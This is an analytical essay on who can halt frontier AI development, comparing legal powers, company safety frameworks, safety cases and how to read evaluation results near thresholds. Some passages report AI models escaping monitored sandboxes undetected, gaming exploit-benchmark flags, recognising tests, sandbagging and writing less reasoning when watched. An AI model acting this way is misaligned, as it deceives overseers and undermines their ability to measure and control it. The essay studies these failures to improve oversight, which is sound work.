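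Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, that they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The episode suggests that an informal request can reach unreleased models quickly, which most statutes cannot do, but it depends on companies agreeing to it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

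### The powers compared

| Authority | Training | Internal use | Release | Speed | Used to halt a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, in Europe | Probably months | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export controls | No, though it can keep foreign staff out | Only by foreign nationals | Abroad and to foreign nationals | Days | It restricted access to two Anthropic models |
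| US president, under the Defense Production Act | Perhaps, by reassigning chips | Perhaps | Perhaps | Days, then a court fight | No |
| FTC, under consumer protection law | Perhaps, with proof of deception or harm | Perhaps | Yes, with the same proof | Months or years | No, but it has had smaller models deleted |
| California and New York, under their frontier laws | No | No | No | Does not apply | No |
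| State courts, under unfair practices and nuisance law | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | Yes | Weeks to years | No; requests pending |
| NSA, by request | Only a line of research | Only a line of research | No power to order | Days | It reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research |
| Chinese authorities | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes, by law | Days | Not publicly |
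| US agency under Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the process | Does not exist |

### Who ought to decide

OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments must set the rules, and that the pace of AI should not be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Few people would openly disagree. A company that builds a dangerous model endangers people who never agreed to the risk and can't vote out its chief executive.

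But OpenAI's proposals would have given a government little control over the pace. According to Khan's (2026) review in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the company's blueprint for a federal law would make federal testing mandatory before release, but the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. The federal tests are supposed to cover recursive self-improvement and loss of control, but Khan warns that states could lose their existing laws years before anyone knows how to measure either one.

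Elected governments may also be too slow. Amodei points out that Congress can take years to act while AI changes completely. Governments can also abuse the power to halt development by using it against companies that refuse their demands. These are good reasons to write the rules early and give companies a right of appeal, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the companies.

In September Karpf wrote that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race, and that Anthropic would revise them whenever they got in its way. He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf thinks that letting an industry shape its own regulation at all is a mistake, and that the FTC could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

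Amodei's November proposals partly answer this. They would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and Amodei now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Strict rules could still favor Anthropic if they required testing that it already does and smaller rivals cannot afford. Excluding companies from the discussion entirely would also cause problems because, as Khan notes, the government currently lacks the access to models, the testing methods and the staff to evaluate frontier AI on its own. It can use the companies' knowledge without letting them choose the rules, but only if it hires enough experts to tell when their advice is self-serving.

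Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, instead proposed a citizens' assembly in the magazine Noema in September 2026. Its members would be ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear experts, deliberate and vote on recommendations. The members have no shares in AI companies and no campaigns to fund. Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large, varied group can often make better decisions than a small group of experts, because its members see a problem in different ways and do not all make the same mistakes.

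An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for earlier cures. AI researchers have no special authority on that question, and citizens could answer it without knowing enough about AI to judge a training run. However, whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefings could strongly influence the answer. An assembly in one country would also have no authority over developers in another.

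Assemblies are slow, and governments can ignore them. France's 150-member assembly on climate change took about nine months to produce 149 proposals in 2020, and the government and parliament then dropped or weakened many of them. At METR's current estimate, AI time horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months. An assembly could therefore help decide in advance what would justify a halt, but somebody else would have to order the halt.

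## Setting thresholds in advance

Citizens or legislators could decide in advance what would justify a halt, but so far AI companies have mostly decided for themselves. Their frontier safety policies list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. It makes sense to write these rules before a company has a finished model, a launch date and a rival close behind.

### The if-then form

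A complete rule has four parts: a dangerous ability, a test for it, the safeguards it requires, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready. Companies often leave the last part vague, but without it the rule is only a plan for building safeguards. METR and Karnofsky developed the idea of these rules in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September.

The test also has to give some warning, because a model can cross a threshold between rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six, in effective computing power, below the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with informal estimates because its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind (Anthropic, 2026). The problem has grown since, because AI time horizons can now more than triple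 in the six months that may pass between Anthropic's risk reports.

### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

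Anthropic does not commit to a particular test. It began with quick tests of biological knowledge, but its models now pass most of them, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity" in its explanation of the February rewrite. In May 2025 it switched on the required safeguards without having settled whether the model needed them, so in practice the trigger was that it could no longer rule the danger out.

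The safeguards are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers (AI models that screen requests and answers), limits on who may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also aimed to find such workarounds itself at least as well as all the participants in its reward program combined. It declared this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

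Anthropic has not said that it would stop if the safeguards prove inadequate. It expects to keep meeting the standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. The policy's promises to delay development apply only to models that pass a different threshold, for automated AI research. A model could therefore become very useful to bioterrorists, and its safeguards could fail, without the policy requiring a halt.

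In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. Under the February version, a model would cross it by significantly helping a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, throughout the design and use of the weapon. A model that greatly helped such specialists but could not replace them might have crossed only the old threshold.

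### What the companies' policies would stop

OpenAI has the clearest rule on training. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) distinguishes High from Critical capability. In biology, a High model could help novices create known threats, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards for a Critical model.

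OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases high-risk AI*, 2025). It has promised to announce any such change and to make sure it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

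Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. By then OpenAI had begun its partial training pause. It had also required its most capable training runs to use a new kind of monitoring that takes roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach was reason enough for these steps, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework at the same time, now that models were reaching levels that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023.

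When a model reaches what Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. The company's February 2025 framework allowed general release only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. That September, Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The approval rule does not cover training. Google has also warned that it may not follow its protocols if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

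Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives the most direct instructions. Meta will not release a model that poses a high risk, and will "stop development" of one that poses a critical risk. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. If a careless competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's model would no longer meet that definition, and Meta could continue development without invoking an exception.

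xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, published numerical limits in August 2025. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions on dangerous topics and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These limits are the easiest in any of the five policies for outsiders to check. They are also weak, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

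| Developer and date of policy | Words that would require a halt | Does it cover training? | Who judges | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Yes, but only for models past the automated research threshold | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful |
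| OpenAI, April 2025 (being rewritten) | "halt further development" | Yes, at Critical | Company leaders, advised by a staff group | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Release "only after" approval of a safety case | No, but it covers some internal use | Internal governance body | May depend on whether others adopt similar rules |
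| Meta, February 2025 | "stop development" | Yes, at critical risk | Senior executives | No halt if others' tools already enable the attack |
| SpaceX's AI division, August 2025 | Models must meet "risk acceptance criteria" before deployment | No | The company | No stated exception |

### The Seoul commitments

All five developers had made a stronger promise in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which the risks of its models would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise covered training and applied whatever rivals did. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to check compliance or punish violations.

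The companies were supposed to publish their policies before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft. By March 2026 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring companies to publish such policies, but not to keep their promise to stop. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with what the company signed in Seoul, because the policy does not rule out going ahead when the risk across the industry is high.

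### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, released in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

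Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. Under the 2023 version, a model that could copy itself to other computers and survive there would need stricter safeguards, but from 2024 this ability only prompted more testing and faster preparation. After finishing one round of full assessments three days late, Anthropic also lengthened the interval between them from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had rushed its testers. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. But it had also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

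Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 24, 2026) removed the promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved strong security against state-backed thieves into its recommendations for the industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

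An appendix sets out new conditions for delay, which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently build one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
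- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise of delay applies in a close race with one careless rival, because the first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead and the second applies only if every close competitor is careful. This is probably when people most want a developer to stop, but it is also when Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do the most harm. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens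 them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit and would "strongly consider" doing so even when the appendix doesn't require it. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The May revision changed the threshold for new biological weapons.

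The July revision changed the threshold for automated research, which a developer can meet in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of progress, with further acceleration likely. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiplied the effective scale of models by 9 each year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Since July, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define.

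On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what the policy then calls for. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including dangerous behavior by its own models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more closely. None of these measures requires a halt, and whether Anthropic must delay development now depends mainly on the appendix, and therefore on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

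### Was the change a broken promise?

Anthropic said it dropped the commitment partly because ambiguous tests had weakened its case for asking others to act and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more capable models. It cited RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Finally, it argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

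Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, defended it more enthusiastically. He had helped invent these policies but said he had never meant them to make one company stop while others continued. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also expects a long period in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince outsiders that it is high. He argued that pausing alone during that period would look like raising a false alarm and would encourage rivals.

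Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's defenses against misuse in biology improved because the policy set a target that many teams could work toward, whereas the requirements for later levels were so daunting that they gave staff little direction. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't want to commit to one in advance because he doubts anyone can specify those circumstances well.

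The argument about pressure is the most persuasive, because it applies whenever a company judges its own models and would suffer heavily from an unwelcome answer. But Anthropic could have addressed that pressure by having outsiders make the judgment. Instead, it reduced the consequences of an unwelcome answer and still judges its own models.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honor. They particularly welcomed reports on models in internal use. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" and that other companies would weaken their policies without becoming more open. They suggested that Anthropic could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety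 goals, or to board approval for models above a certain level.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, or of having made it sound firmer than it was. The exception for rivals was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In February the company wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise before the exception applied. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it explained the change openly, so it did not break its rules as written. But anyone who relied on Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fell behind has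 good reason to feel misled.

### Proving danger or proving safety

A simple threshold lets a developer continue until tests reveal a dangerous ability. Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must stop unless it can argue convincingly that continuing is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it has been in biology. Many proposals combine the two by requiring a safety case once a model crosses a threshold.

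Engineers have long used safety cases for other technology. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that they first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and specify its operating conditions. They then identify possible harms, reduce the risks and gather evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired. Long argues that applying this method to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a safety case limited to the sandbox would have left out the place where the harm occurred.

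The evidence would also have to be very strong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims in order to pursue them later, and wants to reduce that to 0.25%. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before ÷ strength of the evidence

The odds that the model is scheming have to fall from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 400, so the developer needs evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is honest as if it is scheming. Such evidence is hard to find because a clever schemer would try to produce the same reassuring test results as an honest model. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* similarly argues that a developer could reasonably believe a model is probably safe and still be far from able to prove it.

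The AI Futures Project opposes using safety cases to set the pace of AI development now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes a rule that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it can't. Westover argues that the rule wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a company's algorithms and building the dangerous model themselves. It might also slow development too late. Other countries would find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a costly slowdown today. Companies might also avoid testing or releasing models if bad behavior could lead to a halt.

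Westover's most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgment under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. Westover would rather start with blunt limits, such as barring models from AI research for their first six months, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

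Supporters of safety cases can meet some of these objections by widening the rule to require a safety case before training or internal use, as well as before release, and by having the case cover security. A better reply is that blunt limits don't establish when it is safe to continue. After a six-month wait, the model may be just as dangerous, and somebody still has to judge whether it is safe. Westover's own plan includes an attempt at an international ban that would last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely, and deciding whether that science was good enough would require something much like a safety case. Requiring safety cases could also speed up the science, much as Anthropic's ASL-3 target led it to develop better defenses.

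The two approaches therefore work best together. Limits on pace can start before anyone knows how to write a good safety case, and safety cases can later determine how far to relax the limits. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to move in this direction. In October Anthropic wrote that rules against dangerous releases may also need to cover the speed of research, and it plans to publish a framework on pace by January 15 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). The first check in the shared limits that OpenAI proposed on November 30 would be how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the threshold would lie or what would count as passing (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

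### Would a threshold bind anyone?

These questions help to tell a rule that could stop a company from one that probably couldn't:

1. Could an outsider tell that a model has crossed the threshold? xAI's limits pass this test, while Anthropic's thresholds depend heavily on its own judgment.
2. What happens if the tests are ambiguous? A rule that requires action when a developer can't rule out the danger is much stronger than one that waits for proof.
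3. Which activity stops: training, internal use or only release?
4. Does the halt start automatically, or does someone have to order it?
5. Does the person who judges the evidence lose money or status if the answer is yes?
6. Are the required safeguards achievable? If they aren't, the company will be tempted to rewrite the rule as the threshold approaches.
7. Can a rival's behavior cancel the halt, and can anyone outside the company check the facts about that rival?
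8. How quickly can the company change the rule? A year's notice would give staff, the public and governments time to object.
9. Has the company ever given up something valuable because of the rule, when it had no other strong reason to do so?

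## Reading evaluation results near a threshold

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a clearly written threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a program monitored its actions. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in December that 45% of the model's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If refusals count as failures, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs (0.36 × 0.45).

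A security team assessing whether the monitor could contain the model should use the 45% figure, because thieves or later training could remove the refusals. The 16% figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how the model will probably behave next week. From the same data, the security team might keep the model away from sensitive systems while the manager gives it access.

### Showing an ability and showing its absence

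A single success can show that a model has an ability if someone checks how the model did it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out how to produce ExploitGym's flags without solving the problems as intended. Grading only the flags would have credited the agents with skills they had not shown.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a thousand agents attempting the task once each would succeed about 30 times. This calculation accounts only for chance. The model might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a different prompt, and testers can't try everything. To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer has to argue that nobody who gets hold of the model will find a method the developer's testers missed.

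### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. A test gives a false alarm for 10% of the models that lack it. The value of a clean result then depends on how many of the models that have the ability the test catches. By Bayes' rule:

P = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P is the chance that the model has the ability despite the clean result, p is the chance before the test, s is the share of models with the ability that the test catches, and f is the false alarm rate. The table applies the formula to 1,000 such models, 200 of which have the ability.

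| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous models with a clean result | Harmless models with a clean result | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 720 | About 5% | About 67% |
| 40% | 120 | 720 | About 14% | 50% |

A company that continues scaling only when the chance of danger is below 10% would continue after a clean result from the better test but stop after the same result from the weaker one.

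More tests help only if they would miss a dangerous model for different reasons. Four clean results from independent tests, each of which catches 40% of dangerous models, lower the chance that the model is dangerous to just below 5%. But if a model recognizes every test and deliberately underperforms, the three later clean results add no evidence to the first.

Developers often have little idea what share of dangerous models their tests catch. They can estimate this by building models that hide a known ability and checking whether testers find it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this at AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged (underperformed on purpose), and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models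 that weren't sandbagging, which made false alarms more likely.

### Why tests miss abilities

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In an AISI test of a pre-release Mythos 5.2, the model considered that possibility in 96% of runs, according to ifeng. A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96% is not an error rate. But there is evidence that some models change their behavior. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026)). Testers can make tests harder to recognize, for example by removing inconsistencies in the data and tools they give the model.

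If half of the dangerous models recognized a test and deliberately underperformed on it, a test that would otherwise catch 80% of them would catch only 40%. The chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean result would rise from 5% to 14%.

Testers could once hope to notice such deception by reading a model's reasoning, but models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without showing any work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

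Testers also miss abilities because they don't try hard enough to draw them out. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, found that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as giving a model tools or better prompts, improved results more than training with five times as much computing power would. Testers may have fallen further behind developers since then. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as outsiders do. The estimate is rough, but a model that looks harmless when run with an outside tester's computing power may look quite different when run with its developer's.

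Tests can also be too easy. If 95% of dangerous models pass a biology quiz and 90% of harmless ones pass it too, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. The quiz was useful while models failed it, because failure was reassuring. Once they all pass, a model could become far more dangerous without its score changing.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

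Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross if progress doubles and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The company's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from automated research very low, partly based on a staff survey. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but judged that the evidence did not establish it. The survey was small, its questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

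Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. By then its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored near the maximum. The company rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version, which METR read, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have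 been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

The August report was therefore accurate but misleading, because a reader would reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was some way from the threshold.

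### What METR found in November

METR then made its own estimate. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, examined internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves, so they depended on how well Anthropic had drawn out the models' abilities.

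The main public evidence was a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

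Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

If METR's interval around 1.9 is about right, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Whether a company concludes that it has crossed the threshold then depends on whether it waits for proof of a crossing or acts when it can't rule one out. The result also depends on the baseline, which in Anthropic's policy is the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much. METR notes that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

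Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was again its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said other laboratories could learn from the details how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a government. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument, since much of it was open to several interpretations, according to METR.

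The public evidence shows how much internal data can matter. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump with no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can make that argument.

The process also had weaknesses. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

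### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems hard to square with progress that is only twice as fast, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If software alone is to double the overall pace, it has to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Software research in turn depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labor. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of that figure:

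2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about 10. The polls fit this estimate but give it little support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the typical researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, under Cotra's assumptions doubling researchers' output would be far from enough to double progress. Neither a skeptic nor an alarmed observer can infer the pace of progress from the eightfold figure without a model of how research works.

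### The decision of November 10

In early November Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought METR's findings meant Anthropic had already met it. On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

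Anthropic's policy has allowed for this since July, because a doubling counts if the company observes or expects it. That is sensible for a warning, since waiting to observe a doubling leaves less time to prepare. But it makes the August decision harder to defend. The central estimate was just below two and models were still improving quickly, so Anthropic had good reason to expect a doubling soon. It could have declared the threshold met three months earlier on much the same grounds.

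The declaration triggered the logging, security and testing measures in Anthropic's policy. The policy also calls for at least one disinterested outside expert to review the risk reports that cover this work. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

The announcement rested on a forecast, so it did not mean that Anthropic's current models had become more dangerous. Anthropic did not have to stop training or using any model. The six-week delay to pretraining came later, and the policy did not call for it.

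### What the biology trial could not rule out

Models do very well on written biology tests, but it is less clear how much they help people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus.

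About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

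So few people finished the full set of tasks that the trial was too small to show more about it. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from about 7% to 13%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of such a doubling should lower that estimate to about 16% after seeing the result. The trial also provides little evidence about what AI can do for experts, and the models it tested were out of date when the results appeared.

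Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before the trial began. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. OpenAI treated the model as having high capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The trial does not show that either decision was a mistake. Extra filters inconvenience some legitimate researchers and use computing power, but a company can remove them if the danger turns out to be small. A halt to all training would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

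A company that responds to an ambiguous test result by adding safeguards still has to test those safeguards, because they can fail too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in one of its chemical and biological classifiers for 11 months, and it revised its past assessment of the risk.

### Rules for an ambiguous result

A company can make it harder to choose a convenient interpretation after the fact by following a few rules:

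- Before testing, estimate how many dangerous models the test would catch, and set the chance of danger at which work will stop.
- Publish the range of estimates and how much of it lies beyond the threshold. "About two, and we may be over" would have served readers better in August than "not yet".
- After a clean result, try to break it with different prompts, more computing power and further training. Running the same test again is much less useful.
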